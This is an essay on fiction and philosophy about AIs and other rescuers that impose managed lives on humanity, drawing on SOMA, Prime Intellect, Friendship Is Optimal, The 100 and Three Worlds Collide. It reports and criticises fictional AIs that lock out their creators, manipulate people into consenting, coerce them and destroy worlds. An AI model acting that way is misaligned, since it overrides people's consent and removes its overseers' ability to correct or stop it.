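The player controls Simon Jarrett, who has a brain scan in Toronto in 2015 and wakes up on the station in 2104. He finds Amy Azzaro slumped among cables, with artificial lungs breathing for her. A damaged robot with the mind of a worker, Carl Semken, insists that it is a man and can't understand why Simon disagrees. Other staff have become monsters that roam the corridors. Like Tithonus, the people the WAU has kept breathing have life without the things that usually make it worth having.

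The WAU has also stretched its idea of a living person. If a body is beyond repair, it will put a scan of someone's brain into a machine, or restart a corpse. Sheckley's watchbirds similarly stretched "murder" to cover cutting wheat, which most people would agree isn't murder. The WAU's definition is harder to call a mistake, because it is an open philosophical question whether a working copy of a person's mind is a person. Simon learns that he is such a copy, running in a dead woman's body inside a diving suit. He can think, make friends and fear death, so in his case the WAU has arguably succeeded.

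The staff had their own rescue plan. Catherine Chun, one of the station's scientists, built the ARK, a small computer containing a pleasant simulated world and scans of the crew, which she wanted to launch into space. It would save copies too, but the people scanned had agreed to take part and knew roughly what they were getting. Even so, some of them killed themselves straight after the scan, hoping to carry on as the copy.

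If the WAU were allowed to keep people alive only when they wanted it to, it would have to release anyone who asked to die. But many of its patients can't speak, and Carl would ask to go on living because he has no idea what has happened to him. A stricter rule against ever putting a mind into a machine would have prevented Carl's confusion, but it would also have prevented Simon from existing.

Late in the game, Simon reaches the heart of the WAU and can poison it. Johan Ross, a former staff member whom the gel has kept going after death, urges him to do it and end the suffering. But the WAU is the only thing on Earth still trying to keep anyone alive, and Simon is evidence that it may be improving. The player decides, and the choice does not change how the story ends.

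## Happiness supplied by a machine

The WAU gives its patients very little beyond life. The machine in Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* also refuses to let anyone die, but it gives people youth, health and nearly anything they ask for, so their reasons to complain are less obvious. Williams wrote the novel in 1994 and put it online in 2002.

### How Prime Intellect abolishes death

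Prime Intellect is a supercomputer that obeys Asimov's Three Laws. Its chips communicate through the "Correlation Effect", a fictional loophole in quantum mechanics that carries signals instantly over short distances. The owners plan to switch the machine off unless it has a practical use. It looks for a use in the Correlation Effect and works out how to move and alter matter at will.

Lawrence, the programmer who built Prime Intellect, sees the danger within minutes and tries to add three rules to the First Law. The first makes altering a person without permission a violation, second in seriousness only to causing a death. The next does the same for reading people's minds to understand or predict them. Prime Intellect accepts both. It rejects the third, which would forbid it to manipulate anyone's surroundings without permission, because it has just found a hospital where a 106-year-old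 woman called Caroline Hubert is dying of a morphine overdose.

It restarts her heart, removes the morphine and removes her tumours. She hasn't given permission, but on Lawrence's scale a death is worse than an unauthorised operation. It expands into spare silicon to treat her better, reads a medical encyclopaedia, and finds that her remaining problem is old age, which will kill everyone else too. Because it may not let people come to harm through inaction, it now has to end ageing. It also replaces every radioactive atom on Earth with a harmless one, which eliminates nuclear weapons.

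In the next step, which the characters call the Change, Prime Intellect stops tracking every particle in the universe and stores only the properties that matter to people, which gives it enough capacity to look after everybody forever. It also shuts down about four hundred worlds with life, because their inhabitants might one day do the same to humanity. Lawrence describes this threat as "a very small risk of a very great harm". His definition of "human" excluded aliens, so under a lexical ranking their interests could not outweigh even a small risk to humans.

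### Six hundred years of immortality

Lawrence's first two rules protect people from being made content by brain operations, as the humanoids' unhappy patients are, and Prime Intellect mostly has to accept people's wishes as they are. Some people turn themselves into animals or give up having bodies. Others eat or have sex continually and get Prime Intellect to repair the damage. Caroline, who is young again, has become a Death Jockey, one of the people who die in elaborate and painful ways for sport. Under her contract, Prime Intellect may not interfere until the moment of death, when it restores her.

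Prime Intellect's rules forbid it from searching for the pleasure centres in someone's brain, but they require it to obey a person who tells it which neurons to stimulate. Some people find the right neurons by trial and error and never do anything else again. AnneMarie Davis, the nurse who had been stealing Caroline's painkillers, ended up in this state after Caroline took revenge on her.

In his commentary *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams explains the general discontent by saying that happiness is a state, while life is a process. He had met blackjack players so good at counting cards that they could barely hide their boredom while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. The first million had been an adventure, but the second was "just a grind". Blackjack is a simple game, though, and a person could presumably study music or mathematics for six hundred years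 without exhausting either. But besides having mastered everything, Caroline has the problem that nothing depends on whether she succeeds, since Prime Intellect will fix whatever goes wrong.

### Caroline's argument

When Caroline learns about the aliens, she goes to confront Lawrence, who lives alone on a small artificial planet and makes visitors earn their way to him. It takes her more than six months to row and sail across its ocean. She finds a tired man who has no control over his creation. Prime Intellect locked him out long ago and lets him only watch its internal numbers. One of these is the action potential, which compares the harm of doing something with the harm of not doing it:

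*A* = (harm from acting) / (harm from not acting)

Prime Intellect has to act when *A* falls below 1. For reversing the Change, *A* was 37 until Caroline drove Davis mad, which lowered it to about 12. It is now 4.6.

Caroline doesn't try to order Prime Intellect to reverse the Change. She argues with it instead:

1. A person lost in permanent self-stimulation is no longer human, and so is as good as dead.
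2. Given endless time, everybody will fall into this state.
3. So the Change will cause far more death than it prevented.

She adds that she hasn't considered herself human since the Change, because being human means having something to work for. As she talks, the number falls to 1.12. Lawrence protests that there aren't enough resources to restore the old universe, and that the conflict will probably crash the machine. Then he gives in and says he agrees with her, which brings the number to 1.002. He asks Prime Intellect to stimulate the pleasure centre of his own brain. Because even Lawrence asks for this, premise 2 looks much stronger, and the number drops to 0.999.

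Premise 2 has some mathematical support. If each person has a fixed chance *p* of succumbing each year, and nobody recovers, the chance of still being free after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 10,000, about half of all people have succumbed after 7,000 years, and fewer than one in a thousand are still free after 70,000. But the assumption that *p* stays fixed is doubtful, because people who have resisted for six centuries may be the kind who always will. Prime Intellect could also let people out of the trap by requiring self-stimulation to stop after an hour. Neither Caroline nor Lawrence suggests this, although Prime Intellect already insists on a time limit in Death Jockey contracts because of what happened to Davis.

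Even if both premises are true, Caroline's conclusion is a strange reason for reversing the Change, because people die without it too, usually within a century. With *p* at one in 10,000, the average person under Prime Intellect lives 10,000 years before dying. Caroline counts deaths but not years of life. Her argument works on Prime Intellect because the First Law is only about harm, so the good years the machine provides don't offset the deaths.

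A weakness in the machine also supports Premise 1. Prime Intellect has no fixed test of who is human. Lawrence says it roughly defines a human as something that keeps giving it wishes to satisfy, and Caroline points out that this is circular. On such a vague question, it gives great weight to the opinion of one woman, whom it happens to regard as a bellwether for the species.

### What the ending costs

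Caroline and Lawrence wake up young and naked on an Earth without other people or man-made things. They walk to the Ozarks, have several children and try to restart the human race. Lawrence dies after forty-two years. Caroline lives another thirty-one, and before she dies she tells her eldest daughter what happened and makes her promise to keep it secret.

By the time of Caroline's visit, human beings outnumbered the inhabitants of all four hundred alien worlds. All but two of those humans are now gone, including the ones who were enjoying themselves, because of a conversation they never heard about. Caroline's complaint against Prime Intellect was that it changed everyone's life without asking, and she has done the same. She had less excuse, since Prime Intellect was at least saving people who were about to die. Her descendants will have toothache and dangerous births, and the first generation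 will have no partners except one another.

Williams suggests a second reading, in which an unwritten ninth chapter has them wake up back in Cyberspace, the artificial world they had lived in. The empty Earth would then be Prime Intellect's latest attempt to make people happy, after learning that what they ask for is not always what they need. Williams's *So what happend to the Transmigration?* outlines a sequel that starts from this assumption. Much less would be lost in this version of the ending, but the machine would also have supplied the hard, uncertain life that Caroline had fought for.

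### How CelestAI obtains consent

"Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is fan fiction about the cartoon *My Little Pony*. The toy company Hasbro hires a games studio to build an online world based on the show. Hanna, the AI expert who runs the studio, makes the game's ruler, Princess Celestia, a real AI called CelestAI. According to TV Tropes, its one basic drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI soon finds that it can do this best by destructively scanning people's brains and running their minds as ponies inside the game. Hanna has forbidden it to upload anyone without consent.

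CelestAI keeps to this rule, which doesn't restrict how it may get people to agree. It knows a great deal about psychology, thinks far faster than any human and has growing influence outside the game. As TV Tropes notes, it can therefore arrange events so that almost anyone will agree to upload, however reluctant at first, and it does this to a man called Lars. Each upload also leaves fewer people to run hospitals and grow food. As civilisation slowly collapses, the offer looks better each year to those who remain, without CelestAI having to improve it.

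The machine can also repeat its offer after every refusal, and it needs only one acceptance because uploading is permanent. If a stubborn man has a 5 per cent chance of saying yes each time he is asked, the chance that he has said yes at least once after a hundred offers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Letting people change their minds after uploading would make repeated offers much less effective, but they no longer have bodies to return to.

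Readers have disagreed about whether this is a utopia. According to TV Tropes, some had to be told that the story was meant as cosmic horror, not wish fulfilment. Their reading is understandable, since the ponies have good friends, interesting things to do and no fear of death, and CelestAI cares about satisfying their values, not just making them smile. A poster in the Eldraeverse forum's thread *Friendship is Optimal* takes a middle view, calling humanity "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky" because most people survive as recognisable versions of themselves, but wanting much tighter rules on consent.

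Part of the disagreement is about whom to count, and a reader who looks only at the main characters could easily overlook everyone else. Life is excellent for those inside the game, much worse for the last people outside, and worst of all on other planets, which CelestAI takes apart for raw material. It has no reason to spare inhabitants who don't meet its definition of a human being, and they fare even worse than the aliens Prime Intellect shut down.

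The words "and ponies" also limit which wishes CelestAI can satisfy. If someone wants above all to grow old on a farm with real soil, CelestAI can't satisfy that wish through ponies, so it has to offer a substitute or persuade the person to let it change the wish.

### A design that is nearly right

In "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, the machine comes even closer to succeeding. Its maker has told it to make people happy and added 107 precautions. It gives people health and long lives, but it also works out that men and women would be happier apart, so it moves them to separate planets and gives each of them a companion designed to suit them. Stephen Grass, a married man, wakes up beside a charming woman he has never met. Like Bostrom's AI that paralyses faces into smiles, this one knows that people would have wanted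 something else.

Some readers said they would be glad to live there. Yudkowsky doesn't treat a shock like Stephen's as proof that a future is bad. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he argued that even a successful future would disturb people from today if they arrived without time to adapt. Sixteenth-century crowds enjoyed watching someone set a cat on fire, and they might have found today's entertainments baffling. But Stephen has a better objection than shock, which is that he wants his wife and the AI knew that when it took her away.

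One of the 107 precautions destroys the AI when 90 per cent of humanity wants it dead, which happens very soon. The timing is good in one respect, because people judge the AI before their new companions can win them over. But the changes it has made remain after it is gone. The precaution would have been far more useful if it had required people's approval before the AI started.

### The experience machine

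In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. You would believe that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose the experiences for the next two. Nozick expected people to refuse, and thought this showed that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. They want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that human beings didn't make up.

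Prime Intellect's world is closer to Nozick's result machine than to his experience machine, because people there really do meet, fight, travel and build things. The result machine would produce any result a person wanted to bring about in the world. Nozick thought the most disturbing thing about such machines was "their living of our lives for us", and Caroline would surely agree.

The main reply to Nozick is that people may refuse the machine only because they prefer the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave it. When he told them only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, 46 per cent chose to stay. That rose to 87 per cent when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and half chose to stay when they were really a multimillionaire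 artist in Monaco.

Nearly everyone should have left in all three cases if contact with reality outranked everything else. If only pleasure mattered, life in Monaco should probably have tempted more than half of them to leave. Attachment to a familiar life seems to explain much of the result, as the reply claims. But about half the students were willing to give up everything they knew for a real life they knew nothing about, so reality apparently matters too. The exact percentages don't mean much, because these were small groups of students answering a question about an impossible choice.

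In *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence...*, Béchard describes the idea behind his novel *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine*. An AI assigned to protect people realises that they are the greatest threat to one another, so it separates them all for ever and builds each of them a world out of their own desires. When Béchard told a friend about it, the friend replied, "Where do I sign up?" The reply suggests that people with bad lives would have less reason to refuse such a world. Béchard thinks that for many people the dystopia to fear is the present, with its hunger, loneliness and early deaths.

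A starving person has an excellent reason to sign up, but shutting people away alone in pleasant dreams still isn't a good plan. An AI that can rebuild the planet could feed people and leave them together. The friend compared the dream with the world as it is, and should also have compared it with what else the machine could do.

### Gratitude after the fact

Suppose a machine forces its plan on people, and a year later they all thank it. Whether this justifies the plan depends on what led them to thank it.

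In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that your friends have become vampires. They say it is marvellous, and that you can't understand what it is like until you try it. They are sincere, but becoming a vampire changes what a person enjoys, so they would probably say the same even if it were a terrible choice for the person you are now.

The value of their thanks as evidence depends on a ratio:

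*R* = (chance of thanks if the plan is good) / (chance of thanks if the plan is bad)

If people judge for themselves, and 90 per cent of them would be grateful for a good plan and 10 per cent for a bad one, gratitude is nine times as likely when the plan is good, so a grateful person is strong evidence that it was. But if the plan includes changing people until they approve of it, they will all be grateful whether it is good or bad, and their gratitude gives no information about which it was.

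Even proof that people will be content wouldn't justify the machine's plan. If producing gratitude justified an act, a kidnapper could justify anything he did to his victim by giving her a drug that made her grateful. The person who objects today has a claim to decide about her own life, and the contented person she would become, with different wishes, can't give up that claim for her.

Education is a serious difficulty for this argument, because it also changes what people want. A girl who hates practising the violin at ten may be glad at twenty that her parents made her do it. Her gratitude comes from a love of music that the lessons gave her. If gratitude of this kind never counted, her parents and most schools could hardly use it to justify what they make children do.

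But violin lessons often fail. Plenty of people remember them with loathing, which is why the gratitude of the others is worth something. Good teaching also gives pupils the means to reject it, as when a history teacher shows a class how to check sources and one of them uses the skill to prove him wrong. And a child has to get her wishes from somewhere, so leaving her alone would shape her too, probably worse. Stephen Grass, however, is an adult who already has a life and a wife he loves.

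Some schooling does no better than the machine. If a school bans every book that disagrees with it and punishes doubt, its graduates will be loyal whether or not it taught them anything true. People call that indoctrination, and they don't accept the graduates' loyalty as a defence of the school. So the test gives sensible results for education, although ordinary schools fall somewhere in between and every parent instils a few opinions in their child.

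CelestAI is harder to classify. It asks for people's consent before uploading them, and until then it works through conversation, games and kindness, as a good teacher might. But asking is a safeguard only when people might refuse. If CelestAI can get almost anyone to agree, their agreement is no better evidence that uploading is good for them than the vampires' enthusiasm is.

### The Culture, where people can leave

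Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), describe a society in which machines provide almost everything and people are mostly delighted with the arrangement. Enormously intelligent AIs called Minds run its ships and artificial worlds. Nobody needs money. People live for three or four centuries, change sex at will, and have glands that produce recreational drugs on demand.

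In his essay "A Few Notes on the Culture" (1994), Banks defended this as a life worth having. Work there is indistinguishable from play, and no person or machine exploits another. He admitted that people who had solved all their old problems would find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty. To feel useful, even if only indirectly, they need Contact, the part of the Culture that tries to improve other civilisations. Williams would probably agree, though his characters have no other civilisations left to help.

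The Culture also lets people go. In Banks's novella *The State of the Art* (1989), a Contact ship visits Earth in 1977, and Linter, one of its crew, decides to stay. A colleague tries hard to talk him out of it. The ship agrees to remove the bodily improvements that Culture people are born with, and he later dies after a mugging in New York. No machine bound by the First Law could have allowed this, but Mill would have approved of how the colleague and the ship behaved. Departures like Linter's also make the others' contentment more believable, because they show that some people still leave even though the Minds helped raise them all.

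In his essay "Amputation of Destiny" (2008), Yudkowsky objects that the Culture's Minds make the decisions that shape the future, so human beings are no longer the main characters in their own story, though he doesn't claim that they are unhappy or oppressed. Even the few who do dangerous work for Contact seem to do jobs that a Mind could do better. He would prefer not to create such superior minds to live alongside people, and to leave people room to grow.

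One worry about happiness supplied by a machine is that people's own efforts would become pointless, and Banks's *Look to Windward* (2000) contains a good answer to it. A composer asks an AI called a Mind whether it could write music as good as his. It says it could, and he wonders what the point of him is. The Mind describes climbers who struggle for days to reach a summit, only to find a party that came by aircraft having a picnic there. The climbers could have flown too, if all they had wanted was the view. Chess supports the Mind's point, since computers have beaten the best human players for decades and people still love the game.

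This answer is weaker for work that matters because of its results. A surgeon operates so that her patient will live. If a machine would do it better, she should let it operate, though she might reasonably feel that she had lost something climbing couldn't replace. But the only way to restore her old importance would be to let some patients die, which would be monstrous. Yudkowsky could reply that most human decisions aren't like surgery, and that people could keep making the big political choices without anyone dying as a result. Few individuals have much say in those choices now, but humanity as a whole still makes them.

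People who are free to leave also need somewhere to go. The Culture shares its galaxy with many other civilisations, but Prime Intellect controls everything, so even a machine as well-mannered as the Minds could not have offered Caroline a way out.

### Joined humanity in *Pluribus*

Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus* (2025) tells a similar story without a machine. Scientists build a virus from instructions in a radio signal from space, and it joins nearly everyone on Earth into a single peaceful, contented mind. Hundreds of millions of people die in the process. Thirteen people are immune, including Carol Sturka, a novelist in Albuquerque whose partner dies.

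The joined people are kind to Carol and bring her anything she asks for. They also want to find a way to make her one of them, which they compare to throwing a life preserver to a drowning person, but Carol doesn't think she needs rescuing. The virus guarantees that every joined person would tell her joining is wonderful, so she has no more reason to believe them than to believe Paul's vampires.

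They treat consent much as CelestAI does. They need Carol's stem cells to adapt the virus to her, but they promise not to take the cells from her body without her permission. Late in the first season, she finds out that they can get the cells from eggs she froze years earlier. This keeps their promise about her body, but they are going ahead without her agreement.

The objection to a managed life applies even when the manager isn't a machine. The joined also follow rigid rules, which they are as unable to drop as a robot is to drop the First Law. They can't kill, and they won't even pick an apple from a tree, although they expect this to lead to mass starvation. Unlike the machines, they live the life they are offering. They can't be accused of ruling people from outside, as Colossus can, but hardly anyone is left outside to tell them that it is a mistake to starve rather than pick fruit.

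Several of the other immune people don't share Carol's horror. One enjoys the luxury and company that the joined provide him in Las Vegas. Kusimayu, a young woman in Peru, misses her family and asks to join them, which she does in the season's last episode. Almost nobody else had the chance to agree in advance. Once joined, she smiles and walks away with the others, and the baby goat she was cuddling minutes earlier follows her, bleating.

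## Can a rescue be worse than extinction?

Nobody in *Pluribus* tells Carol that humanity will die out unless she joins. Several of the machines do say this about their own plans, and people refuse them anyway. Refusing can sound like a preference for the end of the human race, but it usually means something weaker. Someone who turns down a rescue might be making any of three claims:

- **The rescue is worse than the danger.** Underhill can say that giving up his car is worse than the odd road accident without having any view about extinction.
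- **The rescue is worse than a risk of extinction.** Someone might prefer a 10 per cent chance of a final nuclear war to living under Colossus.
- **The rescue is worse than certain extinction.** Someone who believes this would refuse even if they knew that everybody would die as a result.

### When refusing makes sense

Let free life be worth 1, extinction 0 and managed life *v*, and let *p* be the chance that humanity dies out if people refuse. The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its chance, all added together:

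Refuse: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*

Accept: *v*

Refusing the rescue is better when 1 − *p*, the chance of surviving without it, is greater than *v*, the value of managed life. If managed life is worth 0.3, people should refuse as long as the chance of extinction is below 0.7. If it is worth 0.9, they should refuse only if that chance is below 0.1. When extinction is certain, refusing is worth 0, so it is better only if *v* is negative, meaning managed life is worse than no life.

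Anyone who finds a 69 per cent chance of extinction too great a risk to take to avoid managed life values that life at more than 0.3, because *v* measures how much risk a person would run to avoid it. We can find someone's *v* by asking how likely extinction would have to be before they accepted managed life. A man who calls managed life worthless, but would accept it to escape a one-in-five chance of extinction, values it at 0.8 or more.

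The sum also assumes that the rescue works. If there is a chance *q* that humanity dies out even under the machine's care, accepting is worth only (1 − *q*) × *v*. The joined people in *Pluribus* expect mass starvation because they won't pick fruit, so their *q* may not be small.

In most of the earlier stories, *p* is well below 1. The people of Two Rivers face kitchen knives and car accidents, though Sledge has seen a whole planet destroyed. Byerley's Machines prevent wars and leave people nearly as free as before, so even a modest risk of extinction would justify them. Forbin faces a real but limited risk from the Cold War, and Rehoboam forecasts the end of civilisation, which some people might survive. CelestAI's ponies live so well that refusing makes sense only if *p* is low. The Phools can only gain by refusing, because being turned into discs would kill them. Shepard is in nearly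 the same position, unless being stored inside a Reaper counts as living.

Caroline and Simon come closer to preferring extinction. Caroline swaps a crowded world of immortals for one with two people in it. In *SOMA*, hardly anyone is left on Earth outside the WAU's care, and if Simon poisons the WAU, he is probably judging that Amy and the others would be better off dead.

### The City of Light

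*The 100* is a television series about the survivors of a nuclear war. Its third season ended in May 2016 with a two-part finale called "Perverse Instantiation", after Bostrom's term. In the series, a scientist called Becca built an AI called ALIE to make human life better. About a century before the main story, ALIE decided that the problem was too many people, and it started the war.

ALIE now runs the City of Light, a simulated world where nobody feels pain. People enter it by swallowing a chip. The chip takes away their painful memories, so Jaha, ALIE's chief follower, forgets his dead son. It also lets ALIE control their bodies. The chip works only on people who take it willingly, so ALIE's followers torture people, or threaten someone they love, until they agree.

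Clarke, the young leader at the centre of the series, enters the City and finds the lever that will destroy ALIE. According to Starry Magazine's *The 100*, ALIE then warns her that nuclear power plants around the world are melting down, that 96 per cent of the Earth will be uninhabitable in six months, and that people can survive only in the City. In the account given by The Geekiary's *The 100 3×16 Review*, Clarke asks why ALIE didn't just tell people this instead of torturing them. Becca, who appears there as a simulation, tells ALIE that how it reaches a goal matters too. Clarke says that people overcome pain rather than ease it, and pulls the lever.

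The 96 per cent is a share of the planet, not the value of *p*. If 4 per cent of the land stayed habitable, that would be about six million square kilometres, nearly twice the size of India, which could hold the people left in the series many times over. They would have to reach it and grow food there, so the danger is real, but *p* might be 0.5 rather than 0.96.

It is hard to put the City's *v* above 0.5. E! Online's *The 100 Finale Just Staged a Beautiful Reunion* asks whether life there is survival at all. Its residents can talk, walk about and enjoy themselves, but ALIE can turn any of them into a weapon, and once the radiation came, nobody would be alive to repair the computers. If *v* is 0.3 and *p* is 0.5, Clarke is right to refuse. She also says people will overcome what is coming, so she is accepting a risk of extinction but expects humanity to survive.

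Keeping the City as a last resort would have been better than either choice. If people could live freely for as long as possible and enter the City only when extinction became certain, the value would be:

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × *v*

With the same numbers, that comes to 0.65, compared with 0.5 for refusing outright and 0.3 for accepting. Waiting is never worse than refusing as long as *v* isn't negative. But Clarke couldn't wait, because ALIE was about to delete the switch. By then she also had good reason not to trust ALIE to run a shelter for volunteers.

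In the fourth season (2017), the warning turns out to be true, and the radiation arrives sooner than ALIE predicted. About 1,200 people survive in an underground bunker, as do a handful elsewhere, but most people outside die. ALIE was therefore wrong that only the City could save anyone. The sum makes Clarke's choice look a little better than it was, though, because it gives free life a value of 1 even when the people in the bunker spend six years there and at one point live on human flesh.

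### Aliens who want to end pain

In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), aliens take the role of the rescuing AI. A human starship meets two other species near an exploding star. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and take days to die. The Superhappies have abolished suffering among themselves, feel other species' pain as their own, and have far better technology than the humans or the Babyeaters.

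The Superhappies find human life almost as distressing as humans find the Babyeaters. They propose that all three species change. Humans would lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. As a concession to the Babyeaters, humans would also have many extra infants and eat them before the infants become conscious. In return, the Superhappies would acquire a sense of humour and learn to make art that humans like.

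Akon, the human commander, objects that people have chosen to live with pain. The Superhappies' spokeswoman replies that this choice matters less to her people than to his, and that human children haven't made it. She says a hurt child just wants the pain to stop and doesn't think about what it means.

Her point about children is good, and Akon never really answers it. A reader commenting on the chapter *Three Worlds Decide* suggested switching pain off from birth and letting people switch it on later if they wished. That would meet the aliens' concern for children and leave adults free to choose, but nobody in the story proposes it.

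Akon also notices that the aliens have offered humans more than the humans were going to offer the Babyeaters. His crew had been discussing whether to change the Babyeaters by force. Mill could defend treating the two cases differently, since the Babyeaters are killing others and the humans are mostly enduring their own pain. But anyone who thinks outsiders should never alter a species against its will would have to let the Babyeaters' children die.

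In the "Normal Ending", published on 4 February 2009 according to *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*, Akon accepts. A quarter of his crew kill themselves when they learn the terms, and many people on Earth do the same before the aliens arrive, often killing their children too. Akon is afraid of becoming somebody else, but he can't see why death would be a smaller change. He steps into the alien ship crying, and the last line is "And he lived happily ever after."

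The people who kill themselves seem to value managed life below 0. Akon's puzzlement suggests another explanation, that they believe the changed person won't be them. But that would make the change only as bad for them as dying, so *v* would equal 0 and they would have no reason to die first. To prefer death, they must think it would be bad for this new person to exist, or be so frightened that they want the waiting to end. Fear seems the likelier explanation for most of them, because a life with art, love and no toothache isn't obviously worse than not existing.

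In the "True Ending", another officer, the Ship's Confessor, stuns Akon and takes command. The crew returns to the human colony of Huygens and blows up its sun, which cuts the only known route between the aliens and the rest of humanity. The colony's fifteen billion people have less than four hours to get out. When their president demands more time, her adviser sedates her. The pilot ends the crew's final report to humanity by shouting "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

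Nobody in this story faces extinction, since the aliens want everyone to live, but refusing them means a certain massacre. Suppose humanity numbers 150 billion, so that blowing up the star to block the aliens kills a tenth of it. If the blockade is sure to work, it is the better choice by this arithmetic whenever *v* is below 0.9. If *v* is 0.8 and the aliens might find another way through, the blockade needs a better than 44 per cent chance of working. Even if the crew could meet that condition, the plan would still be appalling. The people of Huygens die so that strangers on other planets can go on having headaches and unhappy love affairs, whereas Clarke runs the same risk as everyone she decides for.

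Many readers preferred the surrender. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* lists this as one of the most common reactions and says it undermines what Yudkowsky intended. Other readers came up with the massacre themselves. Yudkowsky had announced that his second ending would become the true one only if a reader thought of it before he posted the first, and several suggested destroying Huygens.

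### Survival as an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. By that definition, a species that survives forever in the City of Light has suffered an existential catastrophe, because it will never do anything else it might have done.

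The definition groups the two outcomes without making them equally bad, but it does change what *v* measures. So far *v* has compared one kind of life with another, but someone who cares about humanity's whole future must also consider how many lives there would be. Suppose the humanoids keep ten billion people on one planet, each with a life half as good as a free one, while free humanity would have settled a hundred planets of the same size. Then *v* is 0.5 ÷ 100, or 0.005, and people should refuse the rescue unless the chance of extinction without it is above 99.5 per cent.

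Few people would accept that, because it asks everyone alive to run an enormous risk for the sake of people who may never exist. But leaving future people out weakens the case for the rescue, since most of the argument that extinction is far worse than other disasters depends on the many future lives it would prevent. Someone who uses those lives to argue for the machine's rescue can't ignore them when comparing the rescue with freedom.

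However large the future is, it can only push *v* towards 0. If a managed life is good for the people living it, the possibility of a better one doesn't make it worse than extinction.

The word "permanently" also matters, because people might recover from a bad rescue but can't recover from extinction. If free life is worth 1 and managed life is worth 0.1, but there is a one-in-five chance that people will soon win back their freedom, accepting the rescue is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28. This is the best general argument for accepting a bad rescue, but it is weak when the machines have made themselves impossible to switch off, as Sledge's humanoids have.

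### The benevolent world-exploder

One moral principle really does seem to recommend extinction. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that reducing suffering is more urgent than increasing happiness. R. N. Smart replied in a short article, "Negative Utilitarianism" (1958), that reducing suffering can't be our only duty. His argument goes roughly like this:

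1. The only duty is to minimise suffering.
2. If humanity continues, somebody will suffer.
3. A ruler has a weapon that can destroy the whole human race instantly and painlessly.
4. So he must use it.

Smart called this ruler a benevolent world-exploder and thought using the weapon would plainly be wicked. Since the argument looks valid and nobody can deny premise 2, he concluded that premise 1 must be false. People who refuse the machines' plans reason the same way when they are more certain that the conclusion is wrong than that the premise is right.

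Smart's example doesn't refute Popper's whole position, because Popper listed the duty to relieve suffering alongside toleration and resistance to tyranny, both of which would stop the ruler. Simon Knutsson pointed out in *The World Destruction Argument* (2019) that the usual kind of utilitarianism, which also counts happiness, has a similar problem. It implies that the ruler should kill everyone if he could replace them with enough happier beings.

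The principle in premise 1 doesn't support the claim that extinction is better than the City of Light, because the City has no pain. If only suffering counts, extinction and the City both score 0 and free life scores lower, so ALIE could cite the principle in support of the chip.

To show that a rescue is worse than extinction, someone has to point to a managed life with so much suffering or humiliation that the good in it doesn't make up for it. AM's captives have such a life, but AM isn't trying to rescue them. Among the rescue stories, only the WAU's patients come close. The machines that make people comfortable provoke the most argument, but the lives they provide are the hardest to call worse than no life at all.

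### Bias towards the familiar

People tend to prefer whatever they are used to, so they might be horrified by a managed life partly because it is new. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to check for this preference in debates about improving human intelligence. If someone thinks it would be bad to make people either cleverer or less clever, they are claiming that human intelligence happens to be at the best level, and they owe a reason for thinking so.

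The test is awkward for Akon's crew, who don't want less pain and presumably don't want more. It would be an odd coincidence if the amount of pain they grew up with, toothaches included, were ideal.

The crew could answer that less pain would be fine but that none would be too little. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing. Bostrom and Ord allow for answers like this and don't claim that keeping things as they are is always a mistake. But the aliens could probably supply a painless warning of injury instead, so the crew would also need to explain what is good about the unpleasantness of pain.

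The test is much less awkward for Clarke, who can say that a machine should have less control over people rather than more, and ideally none. She isn't claiming that her present circumstances, after a season of fighting ALIE, are ideal.

A second version of the test in the same paper can be adapted to the City of Light. Suppose everyone had lived there for centuries, and somebody offered to restore pain and free will. Hardly anyone would want the pain for its own sake, but many would surely want to control their own bodies again, if they could still want anything that ALIE didn't. That suggests the horror at losing free will is more than a dislike of change, though the horror at losing pain may be mostly habit. De Brigard's students gave similarly mixed answers when asked whether they would leave an experience machine.

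### Objections to the sum

Often the machine itself supplies *p*, the probability of extinction without the rescue. ALIE tells Clarke about the power plants just as Clarke is about to destroy it, when it has the most reason to exaggerate. Only Rehoboam has checked its own forecast. Colossus goes further and creates the danger itself by threatening to kill everyone who disobeys.

ALIE's warning was true, so ignoring the figure altogether would be a mistake, but a person can discount it. Suppose Clarke thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that ALIE is being honest. If she would put *p* at 0.9 if ALIE is honest and at 0.1 otherwise, her own estimate should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5. Better still, she could ask for evidence that people can test, such as radiation readings. A machine that refuses to provide any deserves a larger discount. Discounting doesn't help much with Colossus because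 its threat is believable, though giving in shows Colossus that threats work.

The people inside may put *v* much higher than the people refusing on their behalf do. An outsider who has never lived without pain is guessing at its value. Most insiders are unreliable witnesses because the machine has altered them, but in *The 100* some come back out. Tell-Tale TV's *The 100 Season 3 Episode 16 Review* (2016) describes Abby and Kane, two of the older leaders, as wracked with guilt over what ALIE made them do. Jasper, who took the chip to escape his grief, is wretched without it and kills himself in the next season. The City was probably worth more to him than his free life.

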